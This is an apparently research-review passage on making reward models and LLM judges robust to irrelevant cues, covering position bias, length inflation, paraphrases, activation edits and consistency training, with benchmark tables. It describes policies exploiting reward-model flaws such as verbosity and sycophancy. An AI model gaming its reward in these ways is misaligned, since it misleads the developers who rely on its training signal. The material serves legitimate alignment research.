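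On RewardBench with shuffled positions, PINE raised Llama 3 70B's accuracy from 76.0% to 77.4% overall, and from 78.9% to 87.6% on the reasoning questions. But Qwen 1.5 72B's overall accuracy fell from 72.8% to 71.8%. For Llama 3 8B, PINE reached 73.4% on the reasoning questions, compared with 69.0% for combining the verdicts from both orders. Some of these gains may be misleading, because the format of the responses to RewardBench's mathematics problems reveals which one is right. Letting the responses draw on each other could make that difference in format easier to detect. PINE took about twice as long as normal judging, so it saved no time over a second call, although Wang and colleagues hadn't optimized their code.

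*Set-LLM* (Egressy and Stühmer, 2025) avoids the extra running time but requires fine-tuning the model, so it only partly belongs among corrections without retraining. It starts numbering every option from the same position. If the question ends at position 5, each option begins at position 6, and the text after the options continues from a single later position. Set-LLM also removes the causal mask from the prompt but blocks the options from attending directly to each other. Without that block, nothing would mark which words belong to which option, because words in different options share position numbers, and the model could process "Paris is great, London is awful" and "Paris is awful, London is great" identically.

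Fine-tuning took one to four hours on a single GPU for each model and benchmark. On the ARC-Challenge science questions, an ordinary fine-tuned Gemma 2B averaged 56.3% accuracy over all orders of the options, but was right in every order on only 26.9% of questions. With Set-LLM, both figures were 65.0%. Over five models and four benchmarks, Set-LLM in one run matched or beat a majority vote over all orders in most cases, while the vote could need 24 or more runs. Changing the order of the inputs also changes how a computer rounds its intermediate results, so Egressy and Stühmer had to evaluate in 32-bit precision for the mathematical guarantee to hold in practice, which makes each run slower.

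Egressy and Stühmer tested Set-LLM only on multiple-choice questions, where the options are short. Judging two long responses may depend more on checking one against the other, which Set-LLM allows only indirectly, through the rest of the prompt. Wang and colleagues found that blocking attention between responses without training lowered accuracy on RewardBench, but fine-tuning might fix this. Egressy and Stühmer removed the option numbers from one dataset because numbers impose an order, and the labels "Response A" and "Response B" could do the same.

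Both architectures guarantee perfect swap consistency, so a developer can only assess such a judge by its accuracy.

### Scoring one response at a time

Pointwise scoring also removes the effect of response order, and it works with judges whose internals the developer can't access. For eight responses, it takes eight calls instead of 56. Experiments with balanced permutation showed that the order of the options in the rubric can still affect the scores.

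The main drawback of pointwise scoring is ties. If a judge gives 20% of responses a 3, 60% a 4 and 20% a 5, two responses chosen at random will tie with probability 0.2² + 0.6² + 0.2² = 44%. *TrustJudge* breaks many of these ties by using expected scores, but some commercial models don't provide the probabilities needed to calculate those scores. It also misses errors that only a direct comparison would expose.

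A developer could combine the two formats by scoring each of the eight responses alone and then comparing only those tied for first place, with each pair shown in both orders. If three responses tied, this would take 8 scoring calls and 6 comparison calls, or 14 in total. The tied responses would be close in quality, so some comparisons would still end in a tie.

### Editing a reward model's activations

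The order of options within a prompt can affect even a reward model that scores responses one at a time. *One Bias After Another* found that all five reward models it tested favored answers at particular positions in a list of options.

The study's correction works on activations, the numbers inside the model as it processes a text. To correct for length, the researchers collected short and long versions of correct answers to the same mathematics questions. They averaged the model's final activations for each group and subtracted one average from the other. The result is a direction p, scaled to length 1, that points from short answers to long ones. They then removed this direction from the activations h of any new response:

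h_new = h − α(p·h)p

The product p·h measures how far h extends along p. Setting α to 1 removes h's component along p completely, which is called null-space projection, and a smaller α removes only some of it.

If the model's last layer computes the score as a weighted sum w·h, the edit lowers the score by α(p·h)(w·p). For example, with h = (2, 3), w = (1, 0.5) and p = (0, 1), the original score is 3.5, and full removal (α = 1) subtracts 3 × 0.5 = 1.5, leaving 2. Full removal also erases anything else the model represents along p, including evidence of quality.

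The edit greatly reduced length bias. The researchers generated 64 answers to each of a set of mathematics questions and measured how strongly the scores correlated with length. The average absolute correlation fell from 0.076 to 0.007, and the accuracy of choosing the highest-scoring answer rose slightly, from 62.1% to 62.8%. An older model had rewarded long answers, while several newer ones had penalized them, perhaps because their developers had overcorrected. The edits also reduced a bias against hedged answers in all five models, and position bias in three.

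Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 was 70.1% before the edits. It fell to 69.3% after the length edit, the position edit or all the edits together, and didn't change after the hedging edit. The study concludes that accuracy doesn't fall significantly, but its test only rules out a loss of 5 points, which is about the gap between the first and fifth models on the leaderboard. The edits also tended to narrow the score gap between better and worse responses, which could weaken the signal in reinforcement learning.

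A test of confidence shows how an edit can remove useful information. The researchers added "low", "medium" or "high" confidence to answers and checked whether each reward model favored higher confidence on questions it could answer correctly. A higher correlation between this preference and the model's correctness means better calibration.

| Reward model | No edit | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
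| Skywork-Reward-V2 Qwen3 8B | 0.182 | 0.328 | 0.386 | 0.008 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 Llama 8B | 0.350 | 0.353 | 0.129 | −0.005 |
| AllenAI Llama 8B | 0.271 | 0.332 | 0.102 | 0.055 |

Full removal doubled the correlation for the Qwen model but cut it by more than half for the two Llama models, which were better calibrated to begin with. A developer therefore has to choose α separately for each model, using labeled data.

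Other methods edit smaller parts of the model. SteerRM uses a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that splits activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Suppressing the features linked to style raised accuracy on RM-Bench's Hard setting by 7.3 points, though it could lower accuracy on the Easy setting, where a preference for style favors the correct response. CIRM replaces the activations of individual neurons.

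The linear edit did not fix sycophancy, the tendency to favor answers that agree with the user. *One Bias After Another* used questions that each reward model could answer correctly and added a suggestion from the user. When the suggestion was wrong, the models preferred it on 24% to 63% of questions. The edit could not reduce agreement with wrong suggestions without also reducing agreement with correct ones or causing other losses. The two kinds of agreement seem to share a direction in the activations, so removing that direction affects both. The study also classes a preference for the style of particular language models as resistant to the edit, because that style is mixed up with the content of the response.

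## How are reward models trained to ignore irrelevant changes?

Developers can train a reward model on pairs that show which differences should affect its score and which should not. On benchmarks, this makes the model less sensitive to irrelevant changes but sometimes less accurate on unaltered inputs. Few researchers have then trained a policy against the improved model, and their results are mixed.

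### Giving a paraphrase the same score

Wu and colleagues, who built reWordBench, also trained a reward model to resist the changes in it. They had Llama 3 70B paraphrase every response in their training data. For a prompt x, a response y with the label s, and a paraphrase ỹ, their model r minimizes

(r(x, y) − s)² + α(r(x, y) − r(x, ỹ))²

The first term pulls the response's score towards its label, and the second pulls the two scores together. The second term alone would be useless, because a model could reduce it to zero by giving every response the same score. The main experiments set α to 10.

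For comparison, they trained another model that treats each paraphrase as an extra labeled example:

(r(x, y) − s)² + (r(x, ỹ) − s)²

Suppose the label is 4. The table shows the loss for three pairs of scores.

| Score of response | Score of paraphrase | Loss with α = 10 | Loss with extra examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 2.5 | 0.25 + 10 = 10.25 | 0.25 + 2.25 = 2.5 |
| 4.0 | 3.6 | 0 + 1.6 = 1.6 | 0 + 0.16 = 0.16 |
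| 3.4 | 3.4 | 0.36 + 0 = 0.36 | 0.36 + 0.36 = 0.72 |

Both losses are zero if both scores are 4. When the model can't match the labels exactly, the first loss is lower for two equal scores of 3.4 than for scores of 4.0 and 3.6, while the second is lower for the more accurate but unequal pair. If m is the average of the two scores and d is the gap between them, the second loss equals 2(m − s)² + d²/2. Extra examples therefore also penalize the gap, but with a weight of 0.5 instead of 10.

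The training data came from HelpSteer2, a set of open-ended conversations with each response rated on five scales. Wu and colleagues combined the model's five predictions into one score. They paraphrased only the responses, because paraphrasing the prompts worked less well in early tests. The next table covers the four parts of RewardBench. Each cell gives results for an ordinary reward model, the model trained on extra examples, and the model with α = 10, in that order. The last two columns split the drop in accuracy by type of change.

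| Subset | Clean accuracy (%) | Transformed accuracy (%) | Drop (points) | Drop from paraphrasing | Drop from other changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6 / 93.0 / 90.5 | 78.3 / 80.8 / 82.6 | 15.3 / 12.2 / 7.9 | 5.0 / 3.1 / 1.4 | 15.9 / 12.7 / 8.3 |
| Chat Hard | 70.6 / 67.5 / 66.4 | 54.1 / 54.6 / 57.7 | 16.6 / 12.9 / 8.7 | 6.6 / 6.8 / 6.4 | 17.1 / 13.3 / 8.9 |
| Safety | 84.6 / 79.8 / 78.9 | 75.3 / 72.6 / 73.1 | 9.2 / 7.2 / 5.8 | 11.8 / 2.4 / 3.9 | 9.1 / 7.4 / 5.8 |
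| Reasoning | 86.6 / 85.2 / 84.9 | 65.9 / 67.0 / 69.1 | 20.7 / 18.2 / 15.8 | 4.9 / 4.9 / 5.5 | 21.9 / 19.3 / 16.6 |

The model with α = 10 had the smallest drop on every subset, partly because it had the lowest clean accuracy. Its accuracy on transformed inputs was 3.2 to 4.3 points above the standard model's on three subsets and 2.2 points below it on Safety. Wu and colleagues suggest that accuracy was lower on Safety because HelpSteer2 has no explicit safety examples, but accuracy improved on Reasoning even though HelpSteer2 has no explicit code or arithmetic examples either.

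### Why did paraphrases help with other changes?

Training on paraphrases roughly halved the drop caused by other changes, such as typos and added quotation marks, on Chat and Chat Hard. The benefit was smaller on Reasoning, where the drop fell from 21.9 to 16.6 points. Wu and colleagues didn't test why the training transferred. Paraphrasing changes many surface features at once, so perhaps a model can reduce the penalty only by relying less on all of them.

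Oddly, training on paraphrases barely reduced the drop they caused on Chat Hard, from 6.6 to 6.4 points. Rewording may have erased the subtle differences between some Chat Hard responses, in which case no training could recover the original verdict. An unfamiliar paraphrasing style can't be the reason, because Llama 3 70B wrote the paraphrases for both training and testing. The figure for Reasoning is hard to interpret because the benchmark's own list excludes mathematics and code from paraphrasing.

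This method doesn't require the developer to name a cue, but the reward model trains only on the kinds of variation that the paraphraser produces. Llama 3 70B was instructed to keep the style of each text, so length and formatting probably changed little. A developer worried about those two cues would need other training pairs.

### Do steadier scores select better responses?

Wu and colleagues tested their model with best-of-64 selection, in which a language model generates 64 responses to each prompt and the one the reward model scores highest is kept. They also fine-tuned the language model on responses selected this way. Outputs obtained with the α = 10 model beat those obtained with the standard reward model in up to 59% of comparisons.

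The judge that decided those wins was an LLM, Llama 3 70B, so some of them could come from its own biases. It had also written the training paraphrases, and the reward model may have learned to tolerate Llama's style. To check for length bias, the researchers kept only pairs whose lengths differed by at most three tokens. The win rates were then 58% and 57% for selection and 52% for fine-tuning. Each rate is based on only 100 to 250 comparisons, so the margin of error is roughly 6 to 10 points. The evidence for selection is therefore weak, and the result for fine-tuning is compatible with no benefit.

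### Borrowing responses from other prompts

An earlier method, *RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024), targets cues such as length without anyone having to specify them. The paper points out that if 80% of the preferred responses in a dataset are longer, a model can reach 80% accuracy by counting tokens. If length and quality are perfectly correlated, the data can't show which one people preferred. Likewise, an LLM judge's verdicts alone can't show whether it prefers longer responses or better ones.

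RRM adds training pairs that contain responses to other prompts. Suppose the prompt asks how many legs a spider has, and the borrowed responses are about baking bread. "Eight." is labeled better than any response about bread, however long or well formatted. So is "Six, like any insect.", because the method assumes that even a rejected response is an acceptable attempt at its own prompt. Two responses about bread are labeled a tie, even if people preferred one of them as an answer to its original prompt. The model therefore trains on pairs where length and other features that usually mark a preferred response don't affect the label.

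These pairs only train a model to ignore features it can recognize without the prompt. Whether a response agrees with the user's opinion depends on what the user wrote, so borrowed responses do little to train the model to ignore agreement.

The method raised the RewardBench accuracy of a pairwise model based on Gemma 2 9B from 80.6% to 84.2%. The researchers also trained policies with direct preference optimization (DPO) on pairs of responses labeled by a reward model. Using RRM instead of an ordinary reward model raised the policy's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark with an LLM judge, from 33.5% to 52.5%. However, DPO on a fixed set of pairs is less likely to expose new flaws in a reward model than reinforcement learning is.

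An outside test found similar gains in reward-model accuracy. In their work on *BiasReducer*, Liu and colleagues applied RRM's training procedure to five reward models that had already been trained. Average accuracy rose from 52.5% to 56.8% on RM-Bench's Hard setting, where the wrong response has the more elaborate style, and from 67.0% to 71.6% on JudgeBiasBench. Their own method, which edits each model's last layer, reached 60.8% and 73.9%, but it requires a list of possible cues. RRM might have done better if the models had been trained with it from the start.

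### Changing one relevant attribute at a time

Responses borrowed from other questions mostly teach a reward model to detect whether a response is on topic. Crome, a method from Srivastava and colleagues, also teaches it to detect specific differences in quality. A language model lists the attributes that matter for a question, such as factual accuracy, then rewrites a response to make it better or worse on one of them while changing as little else as possible. For example, it might change "Spiders have eight legs, in four pairs" to "Spiders have six legs, in three pairs", and the reward model should learn to score the original higher.

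To teach the model what to ignore, Crome places the same two responses under an unrelated question and labels them a tie. Neither answers the new question, so their differences in accuracy, length and style should no longer matter. If d is the difference between their scores, the loss is

−½[log σ(d) + log σ(−d)]

This loss is lowest, at 0.693, when d is 0, and rises to 1.127 when d is 2. Under the original question, the loss would be only 0.127 if the better response scored 2 higher. The model therefore has to learn that the same difference can matter for one question and not for another.

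Srivastava and colleagues also tried paraphrases as tied pairs, along with rewrites of the rejected response that kept its style but used the preferred response's content. Training with each kind of tied pair they tested worked better than training without ties. Pairs using unrelated questions gave the best results on RewardBench, while the content-matched rewrites did best on reWordBench. Paraphrases may have done less well because they sometimes change the content by accident.

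A pairwise model based on Gemma 2 9B reached 81.2% accuracy on RewardBench with ordinary training, 82.5% with RRM and 87.8% with Crome. Most of Crome's advantage over RRM came from safety and reasoning. When the model scored each response alone, Crome led RRM by only 2 points overall and did 3.3 points worse on Chat Hard. The pairwise Crome model also did better than RRM on 21 of 23 reWordBench transformations, in the researchers' own reconstruction of the benchmark, which had not been released. Most of that lead came from Crome being more accurate in general, since the transformations reduced its accuracy by 19.8% of the original value, compared with 21.5% for RRM.

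Using Crome doesn't require knowing which irrelevant cues a reward model might follow, but it does require a language model that can identify the relevant attributes. If that language model treats tidy formatting as clarity, Crome could strengthen the bias. The choice of language model seems to matter. Crome led RRM on RewardBench by 5.3 points in the main results, where Gemini 2.0 Flash generated the pairs, but by only 2.6 points when Gemma 3 27B generated them.

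In best-of-N selection on RewardBench prompts, GPT-4 preferred Crome's choice to RRM's in 28.0% of comparisons with 4 candidates and 45.5% with 32. RRM's wins also rose, from 14.1% to 22.0%, because there were fewer ties. At every N, Crome won about two thirds of the comparisons that didn't end in a tie, so its relative advantage didn't grow with more candidates. Crome also outperformed the other reward models on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, where the result doesn't depend on an LLM judge's preferences.

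### Removing cues from what the model reads

Other methods separate a response's features into relevant and irrelevant parts and give the reward model only the relevant part. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2025) proves under what conditions the data contain enough information to separate them.

Their first result requires a measurable stand-in for the cue, such as response length. They assume that hidden variables generate each text, some related to length and others independent of it. If the length-related variables change enough as length changes, the data determine the independent ones, up to a reversible recoding. A reward model that reads only the independent variables can't react to length. But it also loses any aspect of quality that is statistically related to length. For example, if complete answers tend to be longer,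 it may lose information about completeness.

The second result does not require anyone to name the irrelevant cue, but it needs several annotators with different tastes. Every annotator must care about all the relevant variables, and no irrelevant variable can influence every annotator. If they all like long responses, for example, the method will treat length as part of quality. The theorem also assumes that each annotator's reward is a linear function of the variables.

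Ng and colleagues tested only the case with a known cue. In one experiment, they made the phrase "Yes, you are right." a misleading sign of a correct answer in the training data, then varied how often it appeared in the test data. Their model's lowest accuracy across the test sets was 63%, compared with 47% for an ordinary reward model and 49% for random scores. In a similar experiment with shoe reviews, the figures were 60%, 31% and 49%. The method reduced the harm from the cue, but these accuracies are still low for a choice between two responses. The experiments also used BERT and GPT-2, which are small, old language models, so larger models may behave differently.

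*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents CausalRM, which splits a reward model's internal representation into two parts and computes the score from the first. A second predictor is trained to predict people's preferences from the other part, and the representation is trained to make that predictor fail. The method doesn't require a named cue or multiple annotators.

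It isn't obvious that this should work. If length predicts people's choices, training the model to remove predictive information from the second part could push information about length into the first part, which determines the score. CausalRM also limits how much information the first part can hold, but this limit doesn't distinguish relevant predictive features from irrelevant ones.

CausalRM's results are nevertheless encouraging. The researchers put "Sure, here is the response:" before 80% of preferred responses and 20% of rejected ones in the training data, then added it to both kinds equally often in the test data. Training on the altered data instead of the original data reduced accuracy by 11.4 points for an ordinary reward model and 1.7 points for CausalRM.

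### Finding the cues before training

Developers can also look for a reward model's biases and build training pairs to counter them. In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) train a language model to explain why a reward model scored one response higher than another. They test each explanation by adding the behavior it cites to the lower-scoring response, which should raise that response's score, and removing it from the higher-scoring one, which should lower that one's score. Even after training, fewer than half of the explanations passed both tests, so they need to be checked.

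He and colleagues examined 50 pairs scored by the reward model RM-Mistral-7B and identified six features that might bias its scores, including padding, polished language and repeating the user's context. They had GPT-4o add these features to rejected responses, left the preferred responses unchanged, and fine-tuned the reward model on these targeted pairs. As a control, they fine-tuned another copy on the same amount of general preference data. The table gives accuracy for the original model, the copy trained on general data and the copy trained on targeted data, in that order. The first two benchmarks test resistance to misleading features, and JudgeBench tests general ability.

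| Reward model | RewardHackBench | JudgeBiasBench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX Llama 3 | 70.2 / 74.8 / 77.8 | 62.6 / 65.1 / 70.4 | 58.6 / 59.4 / 60.3 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 70.2 / 76.2 / 78.7 | 69.0 / 70.1 / 74.5 | 63.5 / 61.6 / 62.2 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 Qwen3 1.7B | 76.9 / 77.6 / 78.0 | 75.8 / 76.4 / 76.6 | 70.7 / 71.5 / 70.3 |

General data alone produced 60% to 71% of the improvement on RewardHackBench. The targeted pairs made a larger difference on JudgeBiasBench for the first two models, but hardly any for the Skywork model, which was the most resistant to begin with.

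This method doesn't require naming cues in advance, but someone still has to decide which of the discovered preferences are biases. One of the six was for adding precise uncertainty ranges, which can be useful. The targeted pairs also put the cue only in the worse response, so a model could learn to penalize it instead of ignoring it. Crome's tied pairs avoid that incentive.

### What happens when a policy trains against these models?

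The tests of Crome, RewardExplainer, reWordBench's training method and Ng and colleagues' method do not include reinforcement learning. Some 2026 experiments do, and the clearest come from Yang and colleagues. They trained the mathematics model Qwen2.5-Math-7B against four reward models and checked its final answers against the correct ones, without using an LLM judge. GoalRM uses a different training objective to separate good responses from bad ones, while InfoRM compresses its internal representation to filter out irrelevant information.

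| Reward model | Reward model's accuracy on pairs | Policy's accuracy, familiar problem sets | Policy's accuracy, other problem sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | – | 66.9% | 80.0% |
| Standard | 67.9% | 67.8% | 83.1% |
| GoalRM | 68.3% | 72.5% | 88.5% |
| InfoRM | 66.1% | 48.0% | 49.9% |
| CausalRM | 70.1% | 74.0% | 89.6% |

CausalRM produced the best policy, but GoalRM came within 1.5 points, so most of the gain over the standard reward model didn't depend on separating relevant from irrelevant features. InfoRM was almost as accurate on pairs as the standard model, yet training with it ruined the policy, and its predicted rewards diverged sharply from the policy's accuracy. In the dialogue experiment, InfoRM had resisted the misleading phrase fairly well, losing 4.0 points where the standard model lost 11.4. The tasks were different, but developers can't assume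 that a reward model is safe to optimize against because it resists one cue.

Liu and colleagues found that weakening a reward model's biases can change what a policy learns. They edited RM-Mistral-7B instead of retraining it, and compared policies trained against the original and edited versions. Qwen3-4B's average response length rose from 274 words to 331 with the original and to 285 with the edited version. Claude Sonnet 5 rated responses from the policy trained against the edited version slightly higher, at 4.53 out of 10 compared with 4.29. When the policy was Llama 3.2 3B, the edit reduced verbosity and sycophancy but left quality unchanged.

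Both policies learned through Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which can itself cancel some inconsistency in the scores. GRPO has the policy write several responses to a prompt, subtracts their average score from each score, and divides by the standard deviation. If rewording the prompt lowers every score by 1, the result doesn't change. But GRPO can also turn a negligible preference into a strong training signal. With only two responses, the scores become 1 and −1 whether the higher-scoring response leads by 2.5 or by 0.1.

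This adjustment doesn't make the policy itself consistent. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) points out that GRPO never compares responses across two versions of a prompt. If the reward model rewards different things under each version, the policy can learn to answer the two versions differently.

Developers can also correct for a cue during reinforcement learning, without changing the reward model. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), ordinary GRPO doubled the average length of Qwen3-8B's responses on a chat benchmark, from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. A version that rescales rewards to discourage unnecessary length kept the average at 1,178 tokens and still raised the benchmark score from 77.2 to 92.8. Developers have to know in advance that length is the problem to use this method.

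Correcting for a known cue can also create the opposite bias. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) took its rewards from a critic, a model that had learned to predict a policy's success. This critic favored short responses, so the paper tested four strengths of length correction, from none to full. Responses became 35.2% shorter during training without correction and 33.6% longer with full correction. At the two intermediate strengths, they became 4.2% shorter in one case and 12.8% longer in the other. The fully corrected policy reached the highest peak score on the AIME 2026 mathematics competition, 29.2%, up from 21.2% before training, so full correction may have been useful even though it overcorrected length. Developers who correct a reward model for a cue therefore need to check whether the policy develops the opposite bias.

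## How are LLM judges trained to give the same verdict in both orders?

Developers train LLM judges on both orders of each pair to reduce position bias, usually with reinforcement learning. In two experiments on judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters, this cut the share of pairs on which the verdict changed with the order by 30% to 40%, leaving it at 19% to 29%. Training makes consistent verdicts more likely but, unlike an order-independent architecture, does not guarantee them. Researchers have done little to test whether training on both orders also makes judges less sensitive to other irrelevant changes.

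### Why balanced and duplicated data are not enough

The simplest precaution is to balance the training data. Each pair appears once, with the better response first in half of the pairs and second in the rest. A judge that always chose the first response would be right only half the time, so it couldn't learn that the first position is a sign of quality. Some developers go further and include every pair in both orders, as two separate examples.

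Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) point out in *J4R* that adding a swapped copy of each pair to the training data doesn't link the two copies. The training algorithm handles them independently, so the feedback on one verdict never depends on the other. Balanced data don't contain the swapped copy at all.

This matters most when the judge can't tell which response is better. A judge that picks whichever response comes first will be right in one order and wrong in the other, while one that picks the same response both times will be right twice or wrong twice. Both get half their verdicts right on average, so training on correctness alone doesn't favor the consistent guess. Duplicated data can still help indirectly, because a judge that gets better at comparing responses will have fewer close calls where the order can change its verdict.

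An earlier paper, *Teacher-Student Training for Debiasing* (Liusie, Fathullah and Gales, 2024), linked the two orders by averaging a large model's probabilities over both and training a small model to predict the average from either order alone. If the large model gives a response a 0.9 probability of being better when it comes first and 0.5 when it comes second, the small model's target is 0.7 in both cases. This training needs no human labels. For one large model, FlanT5-11B, averaging raised accuracy at choosing the more coherent of two summaries from 61.6% to 68.9%. But the small model would probably also learn any preference the large model has for long responses, because averaging over orders doesn't remove it.

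### How GRPO trains a judge

Most of the newer methods train the judge with GRPO. The judge reads a pair of responses and writes a group of evaluations for the same pair, each with reasoning and a verdict. Each evaluation gets a reward, for example 1 if the verdict matches the known label and 0 if it doesn't. An evaluation's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training makes evaluations with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely.

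Every token in an evaluation gets the same advantage, so training makes correct verdicts more likely along with the reasoning that leads to them. Nobody has to write example reasoning for the judge to copy.

GRPO learns nothing from a group in which every evaluation has the same reward, because all the advantages are zero. If a strongly biased judge picks the first response in every sample, all its verdicts are correct in one order and wrong in the other. Ordinary GRPO treats the two orders as separate groups, so neither provides a training signal. The strongest position biases are therefore the hardest for it to correct, even when the training data includes both orders.

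### J1: rewarding the judge only if both orders are correct

In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) link the two orders through the reward. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on 22,000 pairs of responses to chat prompts and mathematics problems. For the mathematics problems, the worse response has a wrong final answer. For the chat prompts, a language model altered the instruction and answered the altered version, so the worse response doesn't quite fit the original.

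In the basic version, a correct verdict earns a reward of 1. With the consistency reward, the judge earns 1 only if it picks the correct response in both orders. The table shows the average reward for three ways of guessing when the judge can't tell which response is better, assuming length is unrelated to quality.

| How the judge guesses | Reward for each correct verdict | Reward only if both are correct |
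|---|---|---|
| Always picks the first response | 0.5 | 0 |
| Picks at random each time | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Always picks the longer response | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The consistency reward is designed to make guessing by position the lowest-scoring way to guess. But it also rewards guessing by any cue that stays with a response when the order is swapped, such as length or formatting, more than guessing at random. A judge could therefore become more consistent by replacing position bias with another bias. Whitehouse and colleagues compare the two rewards only on PPE Correctness, a set of about 12,700 pairs of right and wrong responses, and on JudgeBench. Neither benchmark isolates the effect of length or style.

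The next table gives results for PPE Correctness, then JudgeBench. Average accuracy is the mean over both orders. The last row is a pointwise judge, whose average accuracy counts each tie as half correct.

| 8B judge | Average accuracy | Consistent accuracy | Flips or ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 54.4% / 54.9% | 30.2% / 32.3% | 44.1% / 37.4% |
| Trained on one random order per pair | 58.0% / 53.9% | 38.3% / 36.6% | 36.7% / 32.9% |
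| Trained on both orders | 58.8% / 57.3% | 39.1% / 42.0% | 36.8% / 27.7% |
| Trained with the consistency reward | 58.3% / 58.5% | 43.9% / 45.4% | 28.7% / 26.0% |
| Trained to score one response at a time | 58.5% / 61.7% | 53.8% / 57.7% | 9.4% / 8.0% |

On PPE Correctness, training on both orders did not lower the flip rate compared with training on one. The consistency reward lowered it by 8 percentage points but did not raise average accuracy. On JudgeBench, the consistency reward lowered the flip rate by only 1.7 points, or 6 of the 350 pairs.

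The JudgeBench results also show that some position bias remained. The judge trained on both orders scored 63.1% in the benchmark's original order and 51.4% after the swap. With the consistency reward, the scores were 52.3% and 64.6%. The gap was about as large but in the opposite direction, which suggests that the judge now favored the other position.

### Does a pointwise judge do better?

Whitehouse and colleagues also trained a pointwise judge on the same pairs. It scores each response separately from 0 to 10, in steps of 0.1, and is rewarded if the better response gets the higher score. The training data only needs to label which response is better, not give each response a score.

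The pointwise judge's consistent accuracy was 10 to 12 points higher than that of the best pairwise 8B judge. But this comparison favors pointwise judges, because a pairwise judge that guesses independently in each order is right in both 25% of the time, while a pointwise judge with random scores and no ties is right 50% of the time. Even the untrained Llama 3.1 8B reached a consistent accuracy of 46.3% on JudgeBench when it scored responses separately, which was higher than any of the trained pairwise 8B judges.

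Average accuracy is a fairer comparison. By that measure, the two trained judges were equally good on PPE Correctness, and the pointwise judge led by about 3 points on JudgeBench. With the larger Llama 3.3 70B, the pairwise judge was slightly ahead on both, by less than 3 points. A pointwise judge therefore removes order effects with little loss of accuracy, but it doesn't clearly improve judgment.

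Taking several samples helps the pointwise judge more than the pairwise judge, partly because averaging scores breaks ties. On PPE Correctness, averaging 32 scores raised the 70B pointwise judge's accuracy from 65.0% to 74.8%, while a vote over 32 verdicts raised the pairwise judge's accuracy only from 72.9% to 73.7%.

RM-Bench, which varies the style of the responses, is the closest J1 comes to testing a cue the judge wasn't trained to ignore. Training on both orders raised the 8B judge's overall accuracy on RM-Bench from 54.0% to 73.4%. But a judge that gets better at finding errors will also score higher, so this gain doesn't show that style influenced the judge less.

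### J4R: comparing evaluations across orders

Xu and colleagues link the orders through the advantage instead of the reward. Their algorithm is called Equivalent Initial State GRPO, or EIS-GRPO, because it treats the two orders as equivalent starting points. Half of the evaluations come from each order. If R is an evaluation's reward, its advantage is

A = (R − mean over both orders) / (standard deviation over both orders) + (R − mean within its order) / (standard deviation within its order)

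Suppose the judge writes four evaluations in each order. Three are correct when the better response comes first, and one is correct when the better response comes second. A correct verdict gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets 0. Within each order, the standard deviation of the rewards is √(0.75 × 0.25) = 0.433. Across all eight evaluations, the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5.

| Better response | Verdict | Advantage within its order | Advantage over both orders | Total |
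|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Correct | 0.58 | 1 | 1.58 |
| First | Wrong | −1.73 | −1 | −2.73 |
| Second | Correct | 1.73 | 1 | 2.73 |
| Second | Wrong | −0.58 | −1 | −1.58 |

A correct verdict gets a larger advantage in the order where the judge usually fails. Ordinary GRPO already has this property, since it comes from the term computed within each order. The joint term helps when the judge is completely biased. If all four verdicts are correct in one order and all four are wrong in the other, the advantages within each order are zero, but the joint term still gives 1 to the correct verdicts and −1 to the wrong ones. The judge can then learn from pairs that it would learn nothing from under ordinary GRPO.

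Xu and colleagues trained CompassJudger-7B, an existing LLM judge, on about 10,000 pairs of right and wrong answers to mathematics and logical reading questions. They tested it on JudgeBench and on their own ReasoningJudgeBench, which has 1,483 pairs covering subjects such as science, logic and common sense. The supervised fine-tuning and DPO runs in the table used evaluations written by Llama 3.1 70B.

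| Training | JudgeBench: consistent accuracy | JudgeBench: swap consistency | ReasoningJudgeBench: consistent accuracy | ReasoningJudgeBench: swap consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1% | 68.9% | 37.7% | 68.6% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 42.9% | 62.9% | 33.0% | 57.1% |
| DPO | 46.6% | 68.3% | 38.8% | 69.7% |
| GRPO, balanced data | 52.0% | 73.4% | 41.3% | 75.5% |
| GRPO, duplicated data, same training time | 51.1% | 76.0% | 38.8% | 71.6% |
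| GRPO, duplicated data, twice the time | 51.7% | 77.7% | 42.0% | 78.0% |
| Joint term alone | 49.1% | 69.4% | 38.0% | 68.6% |
| EIS-GRPO (both terms) | 56.9% | 81.1% | 45.0% | 80.5% |

EIS-GRPO did best on all four measures. Ordinary GRPO on duplicated data came within 4 points of EIS-GRPO on swap consistency but took twice as long to train. A judge's consistent accuracy can rise just because it flips its verdict less often, so these figures alone don't show how much better the EIS-GRPO judge became at judging.

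The lead is also less secure than it looks in the table. On JudgeBench, EIS-GRPO's 4.9-point lead over balanced data in consistent accuracy amounts to 17 pairs. On ReasoningJudgeBench, its consistent accuracy varied with the number of evaluations per pair: 40.9% with 16, 40.7% with 24, 45.0% with 32 and 44.7% with 64. With 16 or 24, it did no better than ordinary GRPO with 32 on balanced data. There is no obvious reason for the jump between 24 and 32, so part of it may be chance variation between training runs.

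### Why did the joint term fail on its own?

The joint term links the two orders, but training with it alone left the judge almost unchanged. Xu and colleagues explain that correct verdicts in the harder order need strong reinforcement but don't get it when the algorithm compares them with the many successes in the easier order.

The paper's numerical example doesn't fit its reward rule. In the example, the best evaluations earn 1.0 in the harder order and 1.5 in the easier order, so the best ones in the harder order look only average. But the rule gives 1 or 0 for the verdict and adds or subtracts 0.5 for the format, so the only possible totals are 1.5, 0.5 and −0.5. A correct verdict in the right format earns 1.5 in either order, which is always above the joint average unless every evaluation earns 1.5.

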